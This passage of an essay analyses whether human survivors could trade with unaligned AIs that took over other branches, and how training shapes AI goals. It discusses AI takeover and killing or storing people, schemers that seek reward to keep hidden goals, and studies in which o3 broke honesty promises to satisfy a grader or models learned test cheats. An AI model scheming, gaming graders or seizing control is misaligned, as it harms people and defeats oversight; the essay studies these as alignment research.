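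These amounts would matter to an AI deciding whether to spare people out of kindness, but much less in a trade, because the survivors compensate the AI in the same units. An AI that values galaxies linearly gains by giving up one and receiving two, however much it could have done with the one. The matter set aside for eight billion people would also be only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

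### Only errors about value types count

Soares's guess of 1,000 leftover bits was about histories, and mistakes about histories affect a deal only if they change how much each value type receives.

Suppose two histories both end with an AI that wants paperclips. One accounts for 8% of the lost branches and the other for 2%, but the survivors' forecast swaps these figures, so it is wrong by two bits about each history. The histories still total 10% of the lost branches in both the forecast and reality, so the AIs that want paperclips receive exactly what they should.

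Grouping histories by value type can reduce the error but never increase it. If histories a and b lead to the same type, its ratio is

(pₐ + p_b) / (qₐ + q_b),

and this always lies between pₐ/qₐ and p_b/q_b. The worst error after grouping therefore cannot exceed the worst error before it. A standard result, the log sum inequality, shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot rise either. It stays the same only if the survivors had misjudged all the histories within each type by the same factor.

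The survivors' error about goals can be much smaller than their error about histories. Suppose a thousand histories are real, all equally common, and the survivors spread their forecast evenly over a million plausible ones. They have about ten leftover bits about histories. If AIs want paperclips in 60% of the real histories and obelisks in the rest, and the plausible histories divide in the same way, the survivors make no error about goals. If only 30% of the plausible histories lead to paperclips, the survivors underrate paperclips by a factor of two, which is one bit, and the other nine bits make no difference to any AI.

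Survivors can also limit the damage without knowing anything about history. If they can list every value type, they can give each one an equal share of what they spend. No type can make up more than 100% of the AIs, so with K types, the survivors underrate none of them by more than log₂ K bits. That is 3.3 bits for ten types, 6.6 for a hundred and about 20 for a million. Equal shares for a hundred types would barely be enough for Matolcsi's year of delay, if survivors spent a hundred-thousandth of their resources. A million types would be too many for that deal, but not for one in which each AI gave up only a star.

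Survivors could therefore be wrong about goals by 1,000 bits only if there were at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ value types, or if their list left out types that exist. Leaving out a type is the worst mistake, because an AI that receives nothing will refuse however large the margin is. So survivors should give at least a little to every goal they consider possible, though each goal they add leaves less for the others.

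None of this helps much if nearly every AI is a type of its own. An AI might want to fill space with a tiny squiggle whose exact shape depends on random numbers used in its training, and see no value in any other shape. No two histories would then lead to the same type, so even after grouping histories by type, a civilisation would be as uncertain about the AI's goals as about its history. The list of types would also be far too long for equal payments to work.

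A nearly correct forecast may still be worth something. Suppose survivors know the general family of squiggles but not the exact shape. If an AI values the other shapes in the family half as much as its own, survivors must make twice as many, which uses up one bit of the tolerable error. If it values them a thousandth as much, the mistake uses up ten bits. That is about all the error survivors can tolerate when they spend a hundred-thousandth of their resources and the AI gives up a billionth of its own.

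## Could an AI tell that the survivors had guessed wrong?

The limits on error in the last section apply to an AI that knows how common its value type is and how much the survivors will spend on it. A real AI would have to estimate both, and it would refuse the deal only if its own estimates showed that the survivors had underrated its value type by too much. A mistake the AI can't detect therefore doesn't harm the survivors. In the comments on his 2024 post, Matolcsi argued that a young AI would know no more than the survivors do about which AIs actually take over. Soares disagreed at length and then gave up most of his argument.

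### Two AIs and a message from God

Soares had said that survivors would spend nearly everything on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi asked how this could matter in a simulation, where the AI only has to be unable to tell what kind of world it is in. He agreed that survivors would be in trouble if the AI knew the real range of worlds much better than they did, because it could then check whether its own world belonged to that range or to their mistaken one. But he saw no reason why a young AI would know more about this than a civilisation spread across galaxies with superintelligent AIs to help it.

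He then left out the many worlds. Suppose the universe contains only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in a simulation that aliens run in another galaxy. The other wants corkscrews and lives in an original world. Their code, histories and surroundings all differ. God tells both of them that they are the only two AIs and that one of them is in a simulation. The simulated AI receives ten real planets if it gives up one of its simulated ones, while the other AI gets nothing in return for giving up a planet.

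Neither AI knows which one it is. If each puts the chance at one half, giving up a planet brings it an average of

(½ × 10) − (½ × 1) = 4.5

planets, so both give one up. The aliens have saved a planet in the original world without copying the AI there, and without finding out that it wants corkscrews.

The corkscrew AI has made a sensible bet and lost. The universe ends up with ten more planets for paperclips and one fewer for corkscrews. The AI would have refused if it had known that the aliens simulate only AIs that want paperclips, because it could then have inferred from its own goal that it was in the original world. The example depends on each AI seeing nothing in its own goal that indicates whether it is in a simulation.

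It also depends on God telling the AI the odds. One commenter pointed out that an AI would be unlikely to believe such a message unless it already thought its universe contained a powerful being, and that would itself suggest a simulation. Without the message, the AI has to work out the odds for itself.

### How likely is a simulation?

Soares hid his answer behind spoiler tags and invited other readers to solve the puzzle independently. He hoped their answers would weaken his belief that most people outside his institute get such questions wrong. He thought the trick was that God's announcement suggests the two AIs are equally real.

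An AI reasoning alone would give some probability p to living in an original branch with appreciable measure. Soares put the probability that a civilisation in such a branch is simulating it at about

p × 2⁻ᴺ,

where N is the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators choose. Entropy measures in bits how widely a distribution is spread, and a choice among 2ᴺ equally likely worlds has an entropy of N. If the simulators could have chosen any of a million worlds, N is about 20, and the chance that they chose this one is about one in a million. They could make up for this by running about a million simulations, but for large N they would run out of planets to pay with.

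N determines how soon they run out. If survivors and lost branches have equal measure, each surviving civilisation must give up about 2ᴺ planets for every planet it wants an AI to spare. At 50 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ planets, or one for every million stars within reach. At 1,000 bits, the survivors have no hope of supplying enough planets. Another commenter calculated that even 100 bits would require more planets than all the matter in the observable universe could make.

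Matolcsi answered with the lottery described earlier, in which survivors use quantum randomness to choose which AI to trade with. A kind of AI that accounts for 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of original takeovers also gets about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the trades, so the two tiny numbers cancel. Greenblatt thought this would work even without many worlds, as long as the AI is more or less updateless and starts from reasonable beliefs.

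So N is the wrong number to use. In the commenter's example, reality is so varied that N is 100 bits even if the survivors' forecast is perfect. Soares later redefined N as the cross-entropy of the simulators' distribution and the real one, which is the average number of bits the simulators' forecast needs to single out a real case. That is also 100 bits here. The AI's chance of being in a simulation falls only as the difference between this cross-entropy and the entropy of the true distribution grows, and that difference is zero when the forecast is perfect.

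### The same ignorance on both sides

Soares expected a great many leftover bits. Matolcsi replied that neither the survivors nor the AI can tell which of the plausible worlds physics really produces. When the AI looks at its own world, it should therefore think physics was about as unlikely to produce exactly that world as the survivors were to choose it. The probability of being in an original branch then also includes a factor of 2⁻ᴺ, which cancels the same factor in the probability that the survivors chose that world.

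In his example, evolved species keep control of their AI in half of all branches, and each species that does runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every original one, so a young AI that knows only this has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. The arithmetic is right if simulated and original takeovers count equally.

The AI then learns that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, its makers have two eyes, and its creator is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts may be almost impossible in an original world, but the AI doesn't know that. It considers each fact equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should stay at 2/3.

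The cancellation is exact only if the AI really has no idea how simulations differ from original worlds. For each thing it observes, it should multiply its odds of being in a simulation by

(how often it expects this in simulations) / (how often it expects this in original worlds).

Suppose the AI somehow knows that the makers have two eyes in 90% of original takeovers but in only 30% of simulated ones. If its own makers have two eyes, its odds of being in a simulation fall from 2:1 to 2:3, or a 40% chance. It is offered ten planets in exchange for one, so the trade is worth accepting at any chance above one in eleven, and it still spares its makers. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength lowers the chance to 18%, and it still accepts. A third lowers it to 7%, and it refuses.

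An AI facing this offer can therefore uncover about 4.3 bits of the survivors' error before the deal fails, since the offer is worth 20 planets for each one it gives up and 2^4.3 is about 20. The survivors may have made far larger errors, but those affect its decision only if it finds them.

### Why an AI believes in its own past

Soares didn't accept that an AI would be so unsure about its own world. He compared its position to the old puzzle of Boltzmann brains. Given long enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form a brain with false memories of an orderly life. Nobody can run the universe backwards to prove that their own memories are true, but people still have good reason to believe in an orderly past. A big bang followed by ordinary physics is a fairly simple explanation for what they see, while if their brains had formed by chance, every detail of what they see would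 need a separate explanation.

Soares expected an AI to reason in the same way. Its world looks like the product of physics, so either physics produced it or somebody is working hard to make it look that way. The AI wouldn't seriously consider that its history might be one that merely looks plausible, so it would have no reason to reduce the probability of an original world by N bits.

An AI in a history that never happened would draw the same conclusion and be wrong. Soares wasn't worried about such AIs, because they don't exist. He admitted that this step felt like "a too-clever-by-half inelegant hack", and that nobody has a good theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason about this.

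The step fails when the survivors guess wrong. If they simulate a history that physics would never produce by itself, the simulation still contains an AI. That AI finds an orderly past and wrongly concludes that its world isn't simulated. To avoid this error, an AI has to allow for the possibility that it is in a simulation based on a wrong guess.

### Do simulations take longer to describe?

A commenter called dxu objected that a simulation needs a longer description. The objection relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that would have produced the observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No real computer could carry it out in full.

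A program that accounts for an original AI has to generate the branching universe and pick out the AI's branch. A program that accounts for a simulated AI has to generate the same universe, pick out the simulators' branch, and then find one simulation inside it. That takes more bits, so the AI should think its world is original. Many more programs contain simulations, and their weights add up, but dxu didn't think this would make up for the extra bits, because most of those programs look for simulators at a much later time, when there are exponentially more branches and many contain nobody who runs simulations. Soares endorsed the argument.

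The appeal to later branches doesn't work if the programs pick branches in proportion to measure. When a branch divides, its successors share its measure, so the number of branches grows but their total measure stays the same. The result depends instead on the combined measure of the civilisations that run simulations and on how many each runs, which are the quantities in Matolcsi's example.

The two descriptions seemed equally long to Matolcsi. For an original AI, the program must specify a branch, the Earth, and the AI's time and place. For a simulated AI, it must specify a branch, the planet where the server stands, and the AI's time and place on the simulated Earth. If running the world on a computer did add length, the survivors could use a real planet where life had evolved, and a distant planet should take no longer to describe than the Earth.

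Soares agreed about the program's length if the simulators could run only one simulation. But they could choose from 2ᴺ simulations, so the program needs N more bits to specify which one they chose. The argument again depends on the leftover bits, and on whether the AI knows any more about them than the survivors do.

A simulated world can even have a shorter description than an unsimulated one. Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that this may happen if the simulators' universe is simpler than the one they simulate. This wouldn't help survivors in other branches, because they live under the same physics as the AI, but it could help a rival simulator with other plans for the AI.

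In a later essay, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi says simulators could also shorten the description by running their simulation somewhere easy to find. A friend of his gives more weight to experiences whose location can be described more briefly. The friend said that creating the hottest object in the known universe "was surely a great benefit to our souls", because such a landmark makes the location of anyone near it easier to describe. Matolcsi finds this weighting very strange, but he has no better one to offer for an infinite universe.

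Matolcsi also warns against basing decisions only on the probability of being in a simulation. In one example, people ask an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, whether they will be glad in ten years that they went to war. The oracle reasons that somebody could simulate this moment millions of times using few resources, concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and predicts whatever the likely simulators would show it. Matolcsi thinks people should consider how much depends on their decision in each kind of world, because far more depends on it in an original world than in a simulated one.

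An AI that wants paperclips should do the same. If survivors ran a million simulations for every original takeover but offered the AI no reward, it would be almost certain that it was in a simulation and still have no reason to spare anyone.

### The bet

Matolcsi was frustrated by then and offered to bet $100. They would choose one or three judges they both trusted, who would read either the thread or a four-paragraph summary. Soares was willing to bet $100 that a majority of three judges would agree with his answer to the puzzle. They began drafting the terms in private, but Matolcsi persuaded Soares before the judges had to decide.

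Soares conceded that the simulators' distribution need not be more spread out than reality in any way that matters. The survivors may be extremely uncertain about which histories happened, but they run their simulations in a real branch with appreciable measure, so physics produces the simulated AIs just as much as the original ones. If the survivors used another species' AI as their sample, their distribution would be very close to the physical one.

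Soares also conceded that AIs should accept the deal even if the simulators' distribution is far too spread out, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference between the values of simulated and original AIs. If they all accept, AIs as a group control more of the multiverse than if they all refuse. Each AI can also expect to control more, because it can't tell whether it is simulated or original. Soares called his earlier argument that simulators can't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

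His point that simulated AIs physically exist explains why an AI can't dismiss the possibility that it is in a simulation, but not why any simulation should resemble a particular original AI's world. His condition on values deals with that problem, because the AI only needs to think that its own goal is about as common in simulations as in original worlds.

The earlier example with three types of AI shows how much this can help. With a margin of 1.5, the AIs that wanted paperclips refused, because they made up half of all AIs but were offered only a quarter of what the survivors would give. If they make the same mistake as the survivors and think only a quarter of AIs want paperclips, they accept, as do the other two types, and people survive in every lost branch. The AIs that want paperclips get back only three-quarters of what they give up, but they have no way of knowing this.

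Soares did not concede anything about how rare survivors are. If hardly any branches survive, the offer is too small whatever the AI believes about the forecast.

### Buying the dead

Soares still thought that the scheme reduces to the simpler sale mentioned earlier, in which a civilisation meets an AI in space and buys stored copies of the AI's makers. He expected such sales to matter much more than simulations or insurance pools.

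A buyer has met the AI it is dealing with, so it doesn't need a forecast. It can ask what the AI wants, or give the AI a star to use as it chooses. Uncertainty about histories or goals doesn't affect the price.

The AI would also give up less than in the other schemes. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guessed that having scanned minds run eventually would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and that much of what the AI gave up would go towards saving the people in the first place. But the AI may have to store the scans for a long time. If the nearest expanding civilisation is 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi estimates, and it and the AI both expand at nearly the speed of light, they will meet after about 50 million years.

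Only a civilisation in the same branch can be the buyer. This excludes human survivors in other branches, who have the best reason to care about these particular people. Soares thought this made the future look "weird rather than nice". Some aliens might buy humans out of kindness and give them good lives, as he hoped humanity would do for others, but other aliens would want them for their own reasons. He counts being saved to disk and perhaps sold to strangers as being killed by the AI.

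He also doubted that most buyers would be acting to honour a bargain. People who say they would rescue dead aliens and teach them about friendship don't usually add that they would do so only for aliens who would have done the same for them. That sounded to him like goodwill rather than a contract, and goodwill varies from one species to another. But he conceded to Matolcsi that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens acting out of contractual obligation is vanishingly small.

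Soares worried that, in trade between branches, distant survivors couldn't tell civilisations that died from ones that never existed. A buyer who pays a star for each rescued species has a similar problem, since an AI could invent extra species and sell those too. But the buyer can at least inspect the planet they supposedly came from.

### What an ideal reasoner could see

dxu argued that Soares had conceded too much. If the survivors' range of plausible worlds is far wider than the real range, nearly all the worlds in it don't physically exist. Nearly all the worlds they choose to simulate should therefore differ from physical reality in some way. An ideal reasoner expects to notice such a difference if it is in a simulation, so when it finds none, it concludes that it is not in one.

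In dxu's most extreme case, an AI finds itself in surroundings that physics produces in one branch and that no survivor anywhere has simulated exactly. An AI that knew this would be certain it was not in a simulation. But dxu acknowledged that the AI would have to distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited reasoner can do. The argument was about Solomonoff induction, and dxu wasn't sure how it carried over to anything less powerful.

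A limited AI can compare worlds only by broad features, such as how many eyes the makers have or how careful their laboratories were. Errors that don't change how common those features are don't affect its odds of being in a simulation, just as errors about histories don't affect a payment if each value type still gets the right share. Suppose the survivors' forecast is off by 50 bits about exact histories, but only three of those bits affect features the AI can compare. Its odds then fall by a factor of eight. In Matolcsi's example, it would still spare its makers, because the survivors offer 20 planets for one.

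Nobody knows how many bits of evidence a young AI could find about whether it is in a simulation. It would need to know how often each feature occurs in original takeovers and in simulations, but it has seen only one world. The survivors have had far more time and computing power, so they could probably have found and corrected any difference the AI could detect. They can also discard simulations in which the AI sees through the deception. Soares made this point himself when another commenter suggested that an AI with good starting beliefs would know whether it was simulated.

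Even so, Soares partly agreed with dxu. He thought it would be pretty hard, even for another superintelligence, to convince a superintelligence that it might be in the early days of an original world when it isn't. The survivors might have to intercept its internal checks on its own reasoning, which would strain the trade and come close to a threat. Matolcsi had suggested something similar, tampering with a simulated AI's calculation of humanity's chances, but he wasn't sure it was ethical. Soares thought the simulators' offers would be worth dramatically less if the deception failed. That hardly mattered to him, because an AI could still sell its makers to aliens.

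Soares was talking about a superintelligence, whereas Matolcsi's plan is aimed at an AI only just clever enough to take over, so both could be right. The AI would have to bind itself before it grew clever enough to see the difference, which might give it only days if AI develops as fast as Soares expects.

Solomonoff induction may also be a poor guide to what a real AI would believe. Cole Wyeth points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that the method doesn't assume the reasoner is running on a computer, although anything that reasons about our universe is also part of it. A real AI would know that it was running on hardware and could reasonably wonder who owned that hardware, so it might take simulations more seriously than dxu's ideal reasoner does.

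### An AI that knows its world is original

Habryka would drop the simulations and trade by prediction alone. An AI offered that deal has no reason to suspect that its world is simulated. It also doesn't have to decide while it is young because, as Matolcsi told a commenter, superintelligences trading this way can take as long as they like to work things out.

Such an AI could discover the survivors' error just by noticing that it exists. Suppose again that the survivors divide their payments evenly among a million plausible kinds of AI, but only a thousand kinds are real, and those are equally common. Before taking its own existence into account, an AI would give its kind one chance in a thousand of being real. If its kind is real, it makes up a thousandth of all the AIs that took over. Its kind's expected share of those AIs is therefore a millionth, the same as its share of the payments.

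But once the AI takes into account that it exists in an original branch, it knows that its kind is one of the thousand. Its true share is a thousandth, and the payment is a thousand times too small. If it acts on everything it knows, it will refuse unless the survivors' margin is at least a thousand. It learns all ten leftover bits from its own existence in that branch, without studying the survivors.

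An updateless AI would keep to the calculation it made before considering its own existence, and spare its makers. An AI that might be in a simulation would also spare them. Survivors simulate the 999,000 unreal kinds as often as the real ones, so it can't infer from its own existence that its kind is real. The simulations therefore matter to an AI that isn't updateless, even one that only maximises paperclips.

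An ideal reasoner needs a stronger form of updatelessness. The laws of physics and the state of the early universe determine which kinds of AI arise and how often, so one that knew both could calculate the true distribution without looking at its own world. It would then have to ignore what it had worked out by calculation alone, much like the agent in Faville's argument who ignores a digit of pi. If it refused, the survivors would have to base their offer to it on the true distribution, and the limits on error from the previous section would apply in full.

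## How varied and how predictable are the values of unaligned AIs?

Survivors can trade with unaligned AIs only if they are not too wrong about which goals are common, and how wrong they are will depend on how AIs come to have goals. Many AI safety researchers expect training to leave an AI with goals its makers never intended, but they disagree about whether anyone could predict those goals. Some expect a mix of odd drives that would be different if the training changed slightly. Others expect training to favour a few kinds of motive, such as wanting a high score from whatever grades the AI's work, because an AI with such a motive does well in training.

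A goal can be odd without being hard to predict. If the unaligned AIs in every branch wanted to fill space with the same meaningless squiggle, survivors would only have to find this out once. Survivors would struggle to trade if goals varied between branches and they couldn't work out how often each goal occurs.

### Which goals are possible

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. For example, an AI could be far cleverer than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any end.

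The orthogonality thesis would hold even if there were moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, because an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent probably won't stay intelligent for long.

Nick Bostrom pictured human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. An alien that had evolved would probably want some things people recognise, such as food or the safety of its offspring, but an AI need not want any of them. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values.

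The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist, but trade depends on which ones people actually build, and how often. Bostrom denied that the thesis makes AIs unpredictable, and suggested three ways to predict them. If designers are able to give an AI a lasting goal, it will pursue that goal. An AI that copies a human brain may inherit the person's motives. And nearly any AI will want to go on existing and keep its goals, because both would help it achieve almost any final goal.

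These methods do little to help survivors forecast an AI's goals. The makers of an unaligned AI did not design it competently, and today's developers don't build AIs by copying brains. The last method predicts much of what an AI will do, but it relies on AIs with different final goals behaving alike, so it can't reveal which final goals an AI has.

### Why training might produce strange goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AIs would develop strange goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, so they get whatever inner mechanisms happen to produce that behaviour. On the book's companion page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, they describe an AI's friendly behaviour as the current balance of many such mechanisms,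 which also depends on how clever the AI is and what it saw in training. An AI that had taken over would be cleverer and would choose most of what it saw, so the same mechanisms could produce quite different behaviour.

Suppose training makes a coding assistant want messages of thanks, because these usually came with high scores. While it depends on its users, it gets thanked by helping them. Once it controls its world, it can produce the messages without users. Which messages it produces may depend on accidents, such as the language most of its early testers wrote in. An AI that wants thanks in Portuguese may not value thanks in Korean.

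Another companion page, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, is about the fictional AI in the second part of the book. It summarises the book's claim that an AI's preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and that small differences will be enough for the AI to prefer a world without people.

That conclusion compares an AI's goals with its makers' intentions, whereas Soares's objection about paperclips and obelisks compares the goals of AIs in different branches, so it needs a further argument. Deep neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AIs, tend to learn simple patterns rather than complicated ones that fit the same data. If this tendency is strong enough, many training runs might arrive at the same simple goal even though nobody intended it. If it is weak, accidents like the testers' language will determine which goal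 each AI learns.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the philosophy of AI risk, doubts that the goals will be so alien. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers begin by training an AI on a vast amount of human writing and other human content, which plausibly gives it many human-like features. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI Claude, has a similar view called the persona selection model, in which a language model can simulate a huge range of characters and the assistant that people talk to is one of them. The company says its assistants are "shockingly human-like" and often appear to express frustration when struggling with a task, although nobody trained them to.

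If an AI's goals come from characters in human writing, survivors whose history split from the AI's only recently have a great advantage in predicting those goals, because they have nearly the same writing. They could list the characters and estimate how often training produces each one. They would still have to work out which characters would seize power, and what those characters would want once nobody could stop them.

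### Why training might favour a few motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) start from reinforcement learning, in which an AI receives a score (its reward) for each attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This process can strengthen or weaken any computation inside the AI that affects its behaviour. They predict that the computations that end up controlling the AI's behaviour will mostly be those that training strengthened because of their effects on behaviour.

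In their example, an AI learns to write code and is rewarded for passing tests and for pleasing a second AI that grades the result. They draw a causal diagram from the AI's actions, through the tests and the grade, to its reward and then its influence after training. We can then place a motive on the diagram and ask whether an AI pursuing it would gain influence. An AI that wants only to pass the correct tests does fairly well, but some tests contain mistakes, and an AI that also satisfies those gets more reward. So if the scoring has flaws, an AI with the motive its developers intended doesn't get the most reward.

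Three kinds of motive score best on the diagram. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. This category also includes AIs that want something closely tied to reward, such as keeping their own influence. A schemer wants something beyond training, such as paperclips in the distant future, and seeks reward because it can make paperclips later only if it gets through training with its goal intact. The third is a kludge, a bundle of narrow motives that each suit some of the tasks and together produce a high score.

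All three can behave identically in training and so earn the same reward, but Mallen and Shlegeris survey other considerations that might favour one over another. Training on a great variety of tasks makes kludges less likely. An AI has no ready-made motive for a new kind of task, but it may be able to work out what would score well, and training then strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. Pressure to be fast makes schemers less likely, because they have to reason from wanting paperclips to seeking reward, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. A schemer may also lose its other goal through disuse if it only ever seeks reward in training.

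One argument for expecting schemers rather than reward-seekers is that a vast number of long-term goals could make an AI a schemer, while only a few goals would make it a reward-seeker. A commenter objected that counting goals is meaningless unless someone also shows which goals neural networks tend to learn.

Developers' own tests may favour schemers too. For example, developers can honestly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A schemer that understands the test will decline, because it wants them to release it unchanged. Laboratories that use such tests may therefore produce different AIs from laboratories that don't, and survivors would have to know how common the practice was.

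### Knowing the kind without knowing the goal

Even if survivors could predict exactly how many AIs are schemers, they still wouldn't know what to offer them in trade. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants obelisks both seek reward in training, for the same reason and with the same success. Selection on behaviour can't favour either, so a theory of that selection can't be used to predict which is more common.

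The counting argument makes this worse. It predicts many schemers because many goals lead to scheming, and each of those goals may be a separate value type. Suppose half the AIs that took over are reward-seekers, and the other half are schemers divided equally among a thousand goals. The survivors estimate that split correctly, but they divide the schemers' share evenly among a million goals that include the real thousand. Each schemer then receives a thousandth of what it should, an error of about ten bits, even though the survivors' theory of motives was correct.

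Schemers are also likely to be more common among the AIs that take over than among AIs in general. Mallen considers them far more dangerous than reward-seekers, which he thinks would more likely than not behave after training much as they did during it. Long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal, so schemers have a lasting reason to seize it. Survivors would have to trade with the AIs that took over, and these may mostly be schemers, whose final goals are the hardest to forecast.

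A reward-seeker's goal seems easier to guess, but such an AI may want only its own reward, which survivors may or may not be able to provide. Kludges are somewhere in between. Their motives depend on which tasks and scoring methods the developers used, so survivors with the training records might be able to reconstruct those motives.

### How luck enters

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that if developers spread the same computing power over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

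A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives much the same result. However unlikely the model's AI is to reason about reward at the start of training, such reasoning dominates by the end if the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

The starting point may matter less than it seems to. Suppose a trait helps an AI score well, and each step of training raises the odds of the trait appearing by 1%. A trait that starts in one attempt in a thousand reaches half of all attempts after about 700 steps. A trait that starts a thousand times rarer, in one attempt in a million, takes only about twice as long, or 1,400 steps.

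But training can't strengthen something the AI never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have paid off, because they never happened to attempt them. Suppose an AI stumbles on a certain cheat once in ten million attempts, and its training consists of ten million attempts. The chance that it never finds the cheat is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁷) ≈ 37%.

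Two laboratories could use the same program and the same tasks, yet by chance only one might get an AI that cheats. Longer training makes this less likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company Reflection used more than 100 million attempts to train its model Beam. If an average of one attempt in 10 million finds the cheat, an AI trained on 100 million attempts has only a one in 22,000 chance of missing it, so practically every AI learns it. Longer training therefore makes AIs more alike in some respects, though whether they acquire a still rarer trait would again depend on luck.

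Early luck can also have lasting effects. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times may stop cheating, and so never discover a subtler method that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris say their model won't be much use if this kind of dependence on the order of events is strong. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the tendencies an AI has before reinforcement learning affect what it becomes.

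Luck of this kind is a much bigger problem for someone trying to predict one AI than for survivors. Survivors only need to know that 37% of such laboratories didn't find the cheat, not whether a particular one did, and they could learn that percentage by repeating the training many times.

### Tests of reward-seeking

It is hard to tell whether an AI wants what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise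 to be honest.

The researchers tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that targeted only capability, not safety. An earlier version broke its promise in 40% of trials when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

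They found a weaker version of the trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents were about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The effect varied in size between evaluations, but on average the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points to 86 after training that taught it to cheat.

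This is the best evidence so far that selection pushes AIs towards a motive people can predict, but it may not hold for every AI. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or something about OpenAI's methods may matter. If the effect depends on the laboratory, survivors would need to know how each laboratory trained its AIs, and not just how reinforcement learning works in general, to forecast their motives.

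### Comparing preferences across models and runs

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models many choices between outcomes and checked whether each model's answers fitted a single consistent ranking. The more capable models were more consistent. Consistency makes a deal easier, because an AI with contradictory preferences may have no settled view of what it would accept in return. But consistent AIs can still want different things, such as paperclips or obelisks.

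They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. This could be because developers train these models on much of the same text. The finding is still encouraging for branches that split off in the past few years, because they share that text too. It is much weaker evidence about a branch that split off in 1950, where other people wrote nearly everything an AI could learn from.

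An experiment with a small Chinese model produced far more variety. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times from the same starting point. Each run used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself, in the same order. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training used that score as the reward. Zhong asked the model to use the scores to shape itself in half the runs, and only to grade its answers in the rest.

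All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model spoke of bliss, another became a Party loyalist, and others claimed human-like feelings or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identities it gave ranged from Llama-3, a rival company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Most of the trained models were fairly consistent from one question to the next, so their answers weren't just random.

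Zhong calls this a toy project, and its design makes variety likely. The model alone determined what counted as a good answer, so whatever it happened to favour early on could reinforce itself. In ordinary training, an external grader pushes every run in the same direction. But early preferences could still reinforce themselves on matters that don't affect the grader's scores, such as what an AI would do with a galaxy.

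The 60 results are more alarming for survivors if AIs divide up their preferences finely. The Good-Turing method, a standard statistical tool, estimates the share of cases that belong to types nobody has seen yet. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If all 60 models count as separate types, the estimate is 60/60, so nearly every further run would produce a new type. But if an AI that loves the universe would accept the same payment as one that speaks of bliss, the two count as one type and the estimate is lower. Survivors could also run the training a million times instead of 60.

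### Why present models are a poor guide

These experiments measured the behaviour and stated preferences of models that people still control. An AI that had taken control of its branch would choose between options that no model has ever had.

AIs with different final goals can also behave similarly. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes depending on the motive behind it. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking covers both an AI that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The late version of o3 could have been either when it broke its promise. Knowing that an AI seeks reward may be enough to forecast its behaviour under supervision, but survivors would also need to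 know its final goal to decide what to build.

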